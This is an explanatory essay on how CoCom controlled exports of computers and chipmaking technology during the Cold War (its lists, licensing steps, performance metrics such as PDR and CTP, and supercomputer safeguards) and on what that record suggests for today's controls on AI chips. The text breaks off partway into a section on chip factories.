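# CoCom's controls on computers and chipmaking, and what they predict for AI hardware controls

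## What was CoCom, and how did it work?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods to withhold from communist states. It operated from January 1950 to March 1994. Its members argued mostly about dual-use goods, which are products or technologies with both civilian and military uses, and rarely about weapons or nuclear materials. Computers, which can run a payroll or calculate the path of a missile, came up more often than almost anything else.

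CoCom is topical again because the United States has, since 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the tools that make them, and has pressed Japan and the Netherlands to join in. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly comparison of the two campaigns, calls them "strikingly similar" and predicts that the current one will be harder to hold together. How far CoCom's record supports this forecast depends on how the committee worked, and its members kept most of that secret at the time.

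### Founding and members

American controls came first. In December 1947 the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, called for the United States to limit sales to the Soviet bloc of goods that were scarce at home or would add to the bloc's military strength. The United States began licensing exports to Europe in March 1948. An embargo by one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another, so the cabinet also told officials to seek matching controls from Western Europe and Canada.

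The US Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study that the CIA released in 2001, describes what followed. American aid missions first negotiated country by country. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list, much shorter than the American one. By the middle of that year it was clear that separate talks would not be enough, and in October officials from Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States met in Paris. They formed a Consultative Group of ministers to set policy. In January 1950 the ministers agreed to create a permanent working committee, CoCom, under the group. The Consultative Group soon stopped meeting, but CoCom continued to operate.

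Even the starting date is a little uncertain. The Commerce study puts the committee's first meeting in February 1950, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), says the committee was at work on 1 January. No founding document settles the date, and there probably never was one. OTA thought the committee was most likely based on a "gentlemen's agreement".

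According to OTA, the first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined early in 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined much later, and Australia joined in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. The 17 members were then every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. During the Korean War, the members set up a China Committee, which applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union until 1957.

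Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality. Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally but not predictably, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) regarded them as major alternative sources of some goods on CoCom's lists. Foreign availability is the term for a restricted buyer's ability to get a comparable good from suppliers outside the controls. Congress first recommended in 1969 that American licensing officials take it into account, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*.

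### A committee without powers

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members had no legal duty to attend, follow its decisions or punish anyone who broke them. Every decision needed unanimous consent, and each government then applied it through its own laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) notes that the quality of those laws, and of the officials who enforced them, varied considerably between members.

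CoCom operated without a treaty. In the late 1970s, West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because some members, above all the French, would not acknowledge it in public, and because parliaments would then have to debate the embargo openly.

Members also shared the work unevenly. In 1955 the Department of Commerce complained that the United States had submitted most of the control proposals and supplied much of the technical and intelligence support. Most other governments, it said, kept no comparable delegation in Paris and spoke up mainly when their own trade was at stake.

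### American aid and the Battle Act

The allies went along with the controls because many of them at least partly shared the American fear of Soviet power, and because they needed American aid. Western Europe was rebuilding under the Marshall Plan, and governments that depended on the United States for grain, machinery and dollars had good reason to listen when it objected to a sale.

Congress turned that dependence into an explicit threat with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of October 1951. People called it the Battle Act, after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on its passage records that the House passed it unanimously and the Senate approved it 55 to 16 after a heated debate.

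The act (U.S. Congress, Public Law 213, 1951) gave an administrator 30 days to decide which goods to embargo. The categories were arms, atomic materials, petroleum, strategic transport materials, and items of "primary strategic significance" for making arms. Starting 60 days after that decision, any country that knowingly let such goods go to the Soviet bloc would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The president could continue the aid if the shipment contained no arms or atomic materials and ending the aid would clearly harm American security, but had to explain the decision to Congress. For less sensitive goods, the act required the United States to negotiate controls with each country receiving aid, and to end aid to any that did not cooperate effectively.

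No president ever used the sanction. OTA could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether officials had avoided a fight with their allies. There is some evidence that they avoided one. When an ally wanted to sell an embargoed item, the US government could consent to an exception in CoCom and then cite that exception as the reason for continuing aid, which technically complied with the act. Publicity may have been more effective, since the State Department's annual report to Congress listed the countries, products and values involved.

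The leverage did not last. OTA compared American aid to Western Europe with that region's trade with Eastern Europe. In the table below, trade is the sum of exports and imports, and all figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | US economic aid | US economic and military aid | Trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
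| 1952 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Trade overtook total aid in 1955, and OTA dates the serious decline in aid from then. But economic aid alone had fallen below trade by 1952, within about a year of the Battle Act, and most of the remaining aid was military. A dollar of aid was worth more to the recipient than a dollar of trade, which yields only a profit margin, so the threat of losing aid kept some force even after trade was larger. By 1979, when Congress repealed the Battle Act and moved the authority for multilateral controls into its general export law, OTA considered that leverage gone. CoCom survived anyway, and officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo still found it useful, though they complained about it and about American conduct in it.

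### The lists

CoCom kept one list for munitions and another for atomic energy, covering fissionable materials, reactors and their parts. Everything else sat on the industrial list, which held the dual-use goods and took up most of the committee's time. The industrial list had three grades:

- **International List I** held embargoed goods. A member could sell one only if the others approved an exception request, which is a member government's request for CoCom's unanimous consent to one sale of a listed good.
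- **International List II** held goods that members could sell up to a fixed quantity, counted in units or in value. Anything above it needed an exception.
- **International List III** held goods that members could sell freely, provided the exporting government kept watch on their use and reported the sale to CoCom.

Most of the disputed goods were on List I, whose ten groups ran from metalworking machinery to rubber products. The lists were confidential, but a patient reader could work out their contents from the national lists that several members published. These were almost identical, and the American one marked which controls were multilateral.

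OTA reproduced one estimate of the embargo list's length, pieced together from national lists and private interviews. The list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, the allies wanted their markets back, and a revision in August 1954 cut the list from 265 items to 170. It also cut the number of quantity-limited goods from about 90 to 20, by the Department of Commerce's count. The embargo list fell to 118 items in July 1958, rose again in the 1960s and had 149 items in March 1976.

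These counts are a poor measure of how much CoCom controlled. Each item was a category with a technical definition, and it could cover a whole industry's output or a single type of valve. The number of items barely changed from the mid-1960s, but members kept rewriting the definitions to keep up with new technology. The definition was crucial for computers because it set how powerful a machine could be before it needed approval.

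The members revised the lists in reviews in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, with another under way in 1979. Several years could pass between reviews, which was a long time in computing. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposals at least four months before the start, and others could then file counterproposals. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and an agreed list took effect after 60 days. Before a review, technical groups in Washington assessed who else could make each item, how easily a buyer could find a substitute, and whether an engineer could extract the underlying technology by taking the product apart. These groups tended to dissolve between reviews, which delayed the American position at the next one.

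### One computer sale, step by step

Suppose an American firm agrees in 1978 to sell a computer to a Soviet ministry. The firm applies to the Commerce Department for an export licence, and officials compare the machine's specifications with the control list. If List I covers the machine, Commerce cannot approve the sale alone, because the United States has agreed not to sell such machines without its allies' consent.

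The case goes to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade and then to a working group of officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. The officials look at what the machine can do, who wants it and why, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. If they disagree, the case goes to deputy assistant secretaries, and then to assistant secretaries if there is still no agreement.

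If Washington backed the request, it went to CoCom in Paris. Each member government reviewed it and decided whether to support the sale in full, in part or not at all. Their representatives met weekly to consider such requests. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further one-week extensions if the requesting government allowed them. Any member could stop the sale by objecting. A presidential task force found that the CoCom stage added an average of 40 days to most American cases. Most requests passed. In 1977 the members rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31.

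If nobody objected, Commerce could issue the licence. The Soviet buyer also signed a letter promising to use the computer only for the declared purpose, but Western governments had few ways to check. One American official conceded to OTA that the letters might have limited effect, but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

A government could still make a sale that the committee in Paris had refused if it declared that its national interest required it. A State Department official said this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government with an awkward case bypassed the committee and talked to its allies at the highest political level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

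A French firm would have applied first to its own government. But if it wanted to resell a machine it had bought from the United States under licence, it also had to apply to the US Commerce Department. This is a re-export control, a rule requiring permission from the country that first exported a good before it is resold from another country. It gave the United States a veto that did not depend on CoCom, which mattered because a good deal of French technology was American in origin.

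CoCom's members also had to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a forbidden user or use through smuggling, false papers or misuse after a licensed sale. In the early 1950s they introduced import certificates, in which the buyer's government confirmed that a listed good would enter the country and come under its export controls, and delivery checks to show that it had arrived. A separate transit certificate stopped goods from crossing one member's territory to the Soviet bloc without permission from the country that first exported them. Austria, Yugoslavia and Hong Kong adopted the import system in whole or in part. These measures covered the shipment of goods and could do little to prevent military use of a computer after it reached its declared address in Moscow.

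### The end of CoCom

Representatives of CoCom's 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to close it, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history. It ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Governments kept CoCom's lists in force nationally until they had a successor to the committee.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, began with 33 members, including Russia, and names no target country. Its members keep common control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale. The Congressional Research Service explains that one member may approve a sale that another has refused, as long as it notifies the rest.

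### The stages of AI hardware supply

AI hardware depends on several supply stages, any of which a government might try to control. Chipmaking tools print, etch and inspect circuits on silicon wafers, and factories use them to make processor chips, which do an AI system's calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips into one closely connected unit, and interconnect carries data between chips and between the machines in a cluster. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that they can deny it to a buyer who has no adequate substitute. The binding stage is the one whose scarcity limits total output at a given time. A chokepoint may not be the binding stage, because a sole supplier can have machines to spare while a stage with many suppliers is at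 full capacity and holds up production. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, want the United States to rally its partners around controls on the tools, much the same task that American officials had in Paris in 1949. In September 2026, the European Union added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to its dual-use list, partly to match decisions that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, had taken the year before (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*).

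## Which computers could CoCom control, and which escaped?

CoCom was good at restricting supercomputers, which a handful of firms built in small numbers and then serviced for years. It could do little to restrict personal computers, and in 1985 its members stopped controlling the simplest ones. The computers between these two classes caused most of the difficulty. Members needed a written limit to decide which of these computers to withhold, but after they agreed on one, the industry kept building faster machines.

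### Measuring a computer

In the 1970s the limits were long lists of separate features. For example, a digital computer was controlled if its internal memory held more than 0.6 million bits, if it had more than 12 memory units attached, or if its tape drives ran faster than 75 inches a second. Another entry covered any other stored-program computer with more than 2,048 bits (256 bytes) of internal memory, which is enough for a couple of sentences of text.

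Until the mid-1980s, almost every computer needed approval before it could go to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study of American controls on supercomputers (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Whether a sale went through depended a good deal on politics. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell several large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled a number of high-end sales, partly in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

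By the 1980s CoCom set its main limits in processing data rate (PDR), a single figure for how many bits a computer's processor could handle in a second. Officials worked it out from times that the manufacturer had certified or published, so nobody had to run the machine. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) set out the calculation. It assumes a fixed mix of work: 85 per cent additions of "fixed-point" numbers (in effect, whole numbers), 9 per cent additions of "floating-point" numbers (the kind with fractions and exponents that scientific programs use) and 6 per cent floating-point multiplications. It then divides the bits handled in an average operation by the time that operation takes:

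PDR = (0.85 I₁ + 0.15 I₂ + 0.40 N₁ + 0.15 N₂) ÷ (0.85 T₁ + 0.09 T₂ + 0.06 T₃)

I₁ and I₂ are the lengths in bits of a fixed-point and a floating-point instruction, and N₁ and N₂ are the lengths in bits of the corresponding numbers. T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the times in microseconds for a fixed-point addition, a floating-point addition and a floating-point multiplication.

A computer with 32-bit instructions and 32-bit numbers that needs one microsecond for each of the three operations has a PDR of 49.6 million bits per second, because the top of the fraction is 27.2 + 4.8 + 12.8 + 4.8 = 49.6 bits and the bottom is one microsecond. (The regulations use the higher of this rate and a fixed-point rate, which is assumed here to be no higher.) In 1984 CoCom set its ceiling at 48, so this machine would be slightly over the limit. If it ran 4 per cent slower, it would score 47.7 and pass. If the original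 machine multiplied ten times faster, it would score only 52.4, although multiplication speed matters a great deal in scientific and weapons work.

The formula coped worse with computers that had several processors. If the processors shared a main memory, officials took the highest PDR and added 75 per cent of each of the others. If each processor had its own memory, they rated each one separately, as though the rest were not there. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a review for the US Commerce Department, showed what could follow. American rules for sales to China then allowed a PDR of up to 155 with 72 million bits of memory, or up to 100 with 134.5 million bits. Lawrence compared two machines built from the same processor, which had a PDR of 88:

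- **Sixteen processors, each with its own 8 million bits of memory.** Each processor counted separately, at 88, and total memory was 128 million bits. The machine was within the second pair of limits, so a licence was possible.
- **Two processors sharing 80 million bits of memory.** The PDR was 88 + 66 = 154. That was too fast for the second pair of limits, and the machine had too much memory for the first, so officials would have refused a licence.

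The machine they could license had eight times as many processors as the one they had to refuse. Commerce had revised this rule by the time the review came out, but Lawrence thought the underlying definitions still didn't cover the designs then on the market. Those definitions had developed over 15 to 20 years, mostly for single-processor machines. Even the Defense Department's handbook on PDR was inconsistent about which parts of a machine counted as memory.

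### The 1984 ceiling and the release of personal computers

On 12 July 1984 the members agreed in Paris to raise the ceiling for the Soviet bloc to a PDR of 48. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) described this as 50 per cent more computing power than before, which puts the old ceiling at about 32. Some of IBM's 4300 mainframes now fell below the ceiling, while Digital Equipment's VAX 11/782, a powerful minicomputer, looked likely to stay above it. In return for the higher ceiling, the members agreed to tighten their controls on the know-how for making computers.

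The agreement came into force on 1 January 1985 and set different rules for computers according to their PDR (Mann, 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*). For a PDR between 5 and 15, a member could license a sale on its own authority and report it to CoCom each month. Between 28 and 48, the other members had 30 days to review the sale, and were supposed to look on it favourably if the buyer was a suitable civilian one. Above 48, the seller's government had to request an exception, which any member could veto.

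American officials disagreed about what they had signed. The Defense Department had told reporters that 48 was a "red line". A Commerce official told Mann that there was no such line and that CoCom had explicitly rejected one, though others at Commerce conceded that there was a threshold in practice. Dan Hoydysh, who handled electronic equipment at Commerce, was not sure whether one member's objection could stop a sale in the 28–48 range. He also worried about terms that weren't defined by numbers. The agreement freed some computers "embedded" in other products, but on one reading of "embedded" it would free nothing, because manufacturers did not build products that way. American firms had complained for years that Washington read the rules more strictly than its allies did, and the vague wording gave them more reason to complain.

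From January 1985, the simplest personal computers needed no licence. The exemption covered computers with a PDR below 2 and no more than 1.15 million bits of memory, or about 144 kilobytes. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica 1985) lists the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80 among the models freed from control, along with basic printers, floppy disks and displays. Goodman and colleagues add the IBM PC-XT. The allies stopped controlling these machines because manufacturers worldwide were making them by the million and selling them through more shops and dealers than any government could watch, not because they had decided the machines were useless to the Soviet military.

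### The 1990 decontrol and the switch to CTP

Washington relaxed its rules again in August 1988, after Congress passed a new trade act. CoCom made a larger change in June 1990, when it took many mass-market computer products off its list. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), part of a review of American export controls, agreed with the decision. It also argued that selling such goods to the Soviet Union was now desirable because it would help private business and the flow of information there.

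CoCom also changed its performance measure in June 1990, from PDR to composite theoretical performance (CTP). CTP is the highest speed a computer could reach in theory, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). It counts both fixed-point and floating-point operations and adjusts for the length of the numbers, so that officials could rate a small office machine and a supercomputer on one scale. For scientific machines, the Mtops figure is close to the older figure in millions of floating-point operations per second (Mflops).

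CTP was still a measure of raw speed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher CTP did not mean a computer would do a given job faster. CTP also barely reflected how well computers passed data to one another, which matters more than arithmetic in military command networks. It remained in use for more than a decade after CoCom ended. In December 2005 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace it with "adjusted peak performance", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put that change into American rules. The new metric was measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second.

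### Supercomputers and the arrangement with Japan

Two CoCom members, the United States and Japan, controlled the fastest computers under a separate agreement. In the early 1980s Japanese firms began to compete with American supercomputer makers, and Washington could no longer expect to control the supply alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate their supercomputer exports jointly under the Supercomputer Control Regime.

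For seven years they worked mainly from a list of named machines, the ten or so fastest available. The controls also covered any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops. The US government published no regulations. Commerce Department officials dealt informally with the few American manufacturers and set the conditions for each sale. This led the firms to suspect that the decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese rivals had an easier time.

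Congress required a published definition in 1988, and it took more than three years to get one. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Supercomputer limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Named machines; new models above 100 Mflops | Unpublished US–Japan arrangement |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | Proposed US definition |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 Mflops, with different safeguards | Revised US proposal |
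| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | US rule, after agreement with Japan |

The 160 Mflops in the first proposal was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. By 1990 the regime had other problems. Several European firms not bound by the arrangement looked ready to enter the market, relations with Moscow were improving, and American manufacturers wanted looser limits. The 1991 agreement replaced the list of names with a CTP limit and gave each government 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

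Manufacturers welcomed the limit at first, but within two years makers of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) found that their products counted as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit. The administration proposed 2,000 Mtops that September and settled with Japan on 1,500 in December. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce Department's export licensing office, put the new limit into force in February 1994, a month before CoCom closed.

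### Safeguards on the buyer

Governments could also allow the sale of a supercomputer to a buyer they did not fully trust, if the buyer accepted restrictions on its use. These safeguards could include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the machine ran, and limits on who could enter the room. After the 1991 agreement, there were five levels of safeguards, depending on the destination country. The United States and Japan required none for sales to each other. Close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements, while South Korea and Sweden had to have a security plan. Buyers in a fourth group of countries also needed a certificate from their own government. Every safeguard applied to sales to countries such as Iran, though the US government would normally refuse the licence.

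American regulations later listed up to 36 possible conditions. Some required the buyer's site to inspect its usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year, and an independent consultant to audit the site every quarter.

Some of these conditions guarded against misuse at the declared site, such as a weather institute running weapons calculations on its supercomputer at night. The National Academies subpanel called this "diversion-in-place". It thought safeguards would work best against moving a machine to another site, and advised against relying on them where violations would be hard to detect. It did see one strong source of leverage over Soviet buyers, since Soviet industry could not maintain Western supercomputers and a supplier could threaten to withdraw its engineers.

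Governments enforced less than the conditions allowed. By 1998 Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They left the safeguard plans to the exporter. American officials visited some sites after delivery, but they usually had no computer training and could confirm little more than that the machine was there. China refused even these visits until June 1998.

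### What made a computer controllable

The academies' subpanel tried to answer the question more systematically. It sorted computer products into four classes by controllability, meaning how far a product's size, price, quantity, suppliers and need for service allow anyone to restrict its movement.

- **Militarily critical products** are wholly or mainly for military use. Munitions rules already covered them, and the subpanel left them aside.
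- **"High-walls" products** are ones that a supplier can keep track of individually. Firms make them in tens or hundreds, with serial numbers, and they are often too large to move unnoticed. There are few suppliers, and the buyer needs their help throughout the product's life. Supercomputers were the standard example.
- **Commodities** are cheap, easy to buy and often easy to replace with something similar. In the subpanel's view nobody could control them, and governments should not try.
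- **"Middle-ground" products** are everything else. The subpanel's examples included graphics workstations, signal processors and the best personal computers of 1991. They sold in smaller numbers than commodities, but many were too small and too easy to maintain for high walls to work.

The subpanel gave commodities a formal definition. A piece of hardware qualified if it met any six of these eight tests:

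1. Manufacturers have made at least 1 million units worldwide, counting successive versions of the product together if necessary.
2. It costs less than $25,000.
3. At least two countries outside CoCom make it.
4. At least two of the following are true of its distribution: it sells through three or more distinct channels, through intermediaries who add value to it, through multiple outlets such as chain stores, or in lots of 100 or more.
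5. Another product could do similar work.
6. It takes up less than one cubic metre.
7. A buyer needs no special qualifications.
8. It needs no service, or firms other than the manufacturer can provide it.

CoCom could not easily control personal computers built around Intel's 80286 chip. Manufacturers had made well over a million, many countries supplied them, and some cost little more than $1,000.

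Only the third test concerns suppliers outside the controls, and a product can fail it and still qualify as a commodity, even if every factory making it is in a CoCom country. This standard is much easier to meet than foreign availability. Under the existing American procedure, officials who wanted to keep a product on the list could demand evidence that the Soviet bloc was already using it. The subpanel found that the agencies argued endlessly over what such terms meant, and that each interpreted them to suit its own concerns.

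The tests were not entirely consistent with the classes either. The subpanel put workstations in the middle ground, saying they did not sell in large enough numbers to be commodities. But a small workstation costing under $25,000 could meet six of the eight tests, failing only those for sales volume and foreign sources.

A supercomputer built from ordinary chips was a harder case, because its parts could belong to different classes. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian specialists, assessed the parts of several such machines in *High-Performance Computing*. They judged the microprocessors practically uncontrollable, because firms made them in volumes of 100,000 or more and a smuggler could pack hundreds into a suitcase. In Intel's iPSC/860, the hardest parts to get would have been the special chips that carried messages between processors. A buyer who had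 those would still have needed Intel's system software, which had taken hundreds of man-years to write and without which the hardware was "all but useless". Transputers, British chips with built-in communication links, offered an easier route. A buyer could connect several hundred of them, use standard software, and reach a theoretical speed of several hundred Mflops, well above the limit at which the supercomputer controls had begun.

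### How quickly a limit aged

The subpanel accepted controls on supercomputers in principle but objected to keeping the limit fixed. It expected desktop computers to pass 100 Mflops in 1991, which would increase the number of sites officials had to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

Its price figures allow a rough estimate of how long a fixed limit could last. A Sun 3 workstation cost about $10,000 per MIPS (million instructions per second) at its launch in 1985. In 1990 Sun's latest model cost less than $750 per MIPS, or 7.5 per cent as much. If r is the share of the price left after one year, then r⁵ = 0.075 and r is about 0.60. The price of computing therefore fell by about 40 per cent a year, and a buyer with a fixed budget could get about 1.68 times as much computing power each year.

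Suppose a government sets its limit at ten times the performance of a commodity machine. If commodity performance grows by a factor of 1.68 a year, commodity machines reach the limit after about 4.4 years, since 1.68^4.4 ≈ 10. After three years, a normal gap between CoCom's reviews, the margin has shrunk from ten times to about two.

The estimate is based on two prices from one manufacturer, and price is only one of the things that made a computer hard to control. If anything, it slightly understates the pace, because the 1990 figure is an upper bound. It also assumes buyers' budgets stayed the same.

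The actual limit rose far more slowly than this for most of the time it was in force. It went from 100 Mflops in 1984 to 195 Mtops in 1991, roughly a doubling if the two units are treated as equal. At the workstation rate, computing per dollar would have grown about 38-fold in those seven years. The jump to 1,500 Mtops in 1994 narrowed the gap, but over the whole decade the limit rose 15-fold, while computing per dollar would have grown nearly 180-fold at the workstation rate. The problem was hidden for a while because supercomputers had started so far ahead that ordinary machines needed several years to catch up.

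The subpanel proposed two remedies. Governments could define a supercomputer by rank, as one of the most powerful few per cent of machines in use, so that the limit would rise automatically. They could also let controls on most products expire unless an agency objected, after ten years for a machine costing $1 million or more and after two years for one costing $4,000 or less. The exception was manufacturing equipment, which stays useful for much longer. The subpanel wanted governments to license it individually for as long as it lasted.

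### The Stanford study's two bounds

In 1995 the Clinton administration was reviewing its computer controls again, and the Commerce and Defense departments paid for an outside study to help set the next limit. Seymour Goodman, who had chaired the academies' subpanel, led it. Goodman and colleagues began from three premises that have to hold if controls on supercomputers are to make sense:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need supercomputers, and without them a country can solve these problems badly or not at all.
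2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. Supercomputers have features that make effective control possible.

The first two conditions are needed to justify the policy, and the third to carry it out. According to the paper, all three held during the Cold War. It called the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired a Western supercomputer and put it to use.

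This is the best evidence that CoCom could control some computers, although Western officials would never have heard about a perfectly successful covert purchase. Two things make the finding easier to believe. A supercomputer of the period was large and needed its maker's engineers, so it would have been hard to run in secret for long. Goodman's 1994 paper with Russian colleagues also describes Soviet policy as forbidding supercomputer designers to use Western components and leaving users to rely almost entirely on domestic machines. That policy would have reduced the number of attempts to buy Western machines, so the controls should not get all the credit.

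The study quantified its premises for the 1990s. The third premise gives a lower bound on the performance that governments can control. Below it, so many machines are in circulation, from so many sellers, that governments cannot realistically keep them from a determined buyer. The study considered machines' power, size, numbers made, sales channels and ease of upgrading, and assumed that a new product took about two years to become uncontrollable. It estimated the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

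Under the first premise, the upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding important military use above the lower bound, because a higher limit would remove controls on the computers that use requires. One group of research and design uses began at about 7,000 Mtops. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A sensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between the lower bound of 5,000 Mtops and 7,000 Mtops.

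The authors expected the gap to close soon, with the lower bound passing the first group of uses by 1997 and the second before 2000. They suspected that most military uses of supercomputers were already possible, or soon would be, on machines that nobody could control. They wanted the government to repeat the exercise every year and consider what to do if no valid limit remained. The study took about three months and gave little attention to networks of ordinary computers, which the authors expected to weaken the controls further.

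### The dispute over "uncontrollable"

The administration changed the rules in January 1996. It dropped licences for most sales below 2,000 Mtops and divided the world into four groups of countries. Civilian buyers in Russia and China could buy machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, while military buyers there needed one from 2,000 Mtops upward. Licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

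GAO examined the decision in 1998, after American machines had turned up in Russian and Chinese weapons establishments, and found two main faults in the study behind it. First, Goodman and colleagues offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops could not be controlled. They listed the factors that mattered but set only vague thresholds; for example, the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. They also said that control would cost too much without estimating the cost. Second, they had been asked to assess what particular countries could do with supercomputers, but they looked only at American uses.

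On the first charge, GAO's witnesses told the Senate that the authors had said their information was good enough for their theoretical approach. The authors did not have figures for how many machines were in use at each level. The witnesses said the authors were less confident about their definition of "uncontrollable" and admitted that they had not met its terms. This account appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the printed record of a September 1998 hearing. On the second charge, Goodman said that the government did not collect the data such an assessment would need. GAO accepted that the assessment had been impossible without government information, but still thought the administration should have done it before changing the rules.

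GAO and the Commerce Department also meant different things by control. GAO asked about foreign availability and found very little. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and their few foreign rivals were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had controls of their own. One US official thought that Russia had never built a machine faster than 2,000 Mtops. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told the senators that foreign availability mattered much less than it once had, because thousands of American computers were already in circulation abroad, many countries did not restrict their resale, and buyers could order second-hand ones over the internet. Both could be right, since the United States could have been almost the only source of these machines and still have lost track of them.

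Some of the missing numbers emerged during the argument. Reinsch said that manufacturers had sold millions of computers rated at up to 400 Mtops, tens of thousands between 400 and 1,000, thousands between 1,000 and 5,000, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and only hundreds above that. GAO counted 3,967 American exports of computers rated at 2,000 Mtops or more between January 1996 and September 1997, of which about 3,400, or 85 per cent, were between 2,000 and 5,000. Those totals are in or near the range in which Goodman and colleagues had expected tracking to become difficult. But GAO counted sales made after the rules had changed, so its numbers partly reflect the policy. The count includes 77 machines that went to China without individual licences.

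Reinsch also disputed the first premise. He argued that engineers had designed every bomb in the American nuclear arsenal with less computing power than many workstations then offered, and that experience and test data mattered more than speed. A June 1998 Energy Department study supported part of his argument, finding that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state was likely to build. But it also found that supercomputers could help an established programme with good test data, and that China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

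Neither side had measured how often a buyer whom Washington would have refused could get such a machine anyway. At least one such buyer, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, did get them. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law over computers that had gone to the laboratory, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had bought a permitted machine and secretly upgraded it past the limit.

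## Did the controls cover chipmaking equipment and know-how?

CoCom's members were controlling the means of making semiconductors by 1969, when France sought American consent to sell Poland the technology for making transistors. Know-how was harder to control than equipment because customs officers can stop a machine at a border, but much of what a chip factory needs is in drawings and its engineers' heads. As late as 1984, no other member had legal controls on exporting know-how to match those of the United States.

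### What a chip factory needs

A chip factory builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Furnaces and deposition machines lay down thin films. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines add traces of different elements to selected areas to change how those areas conduct electricity. The factory repeats the cycle for each layer and inspects the wafer along the way. It then tests the chips, cuts them apart and seals them in packages. The factory also needs very pure silicon and chemicals, a supply of spare parts, and staff who can keep the machines adjusted.

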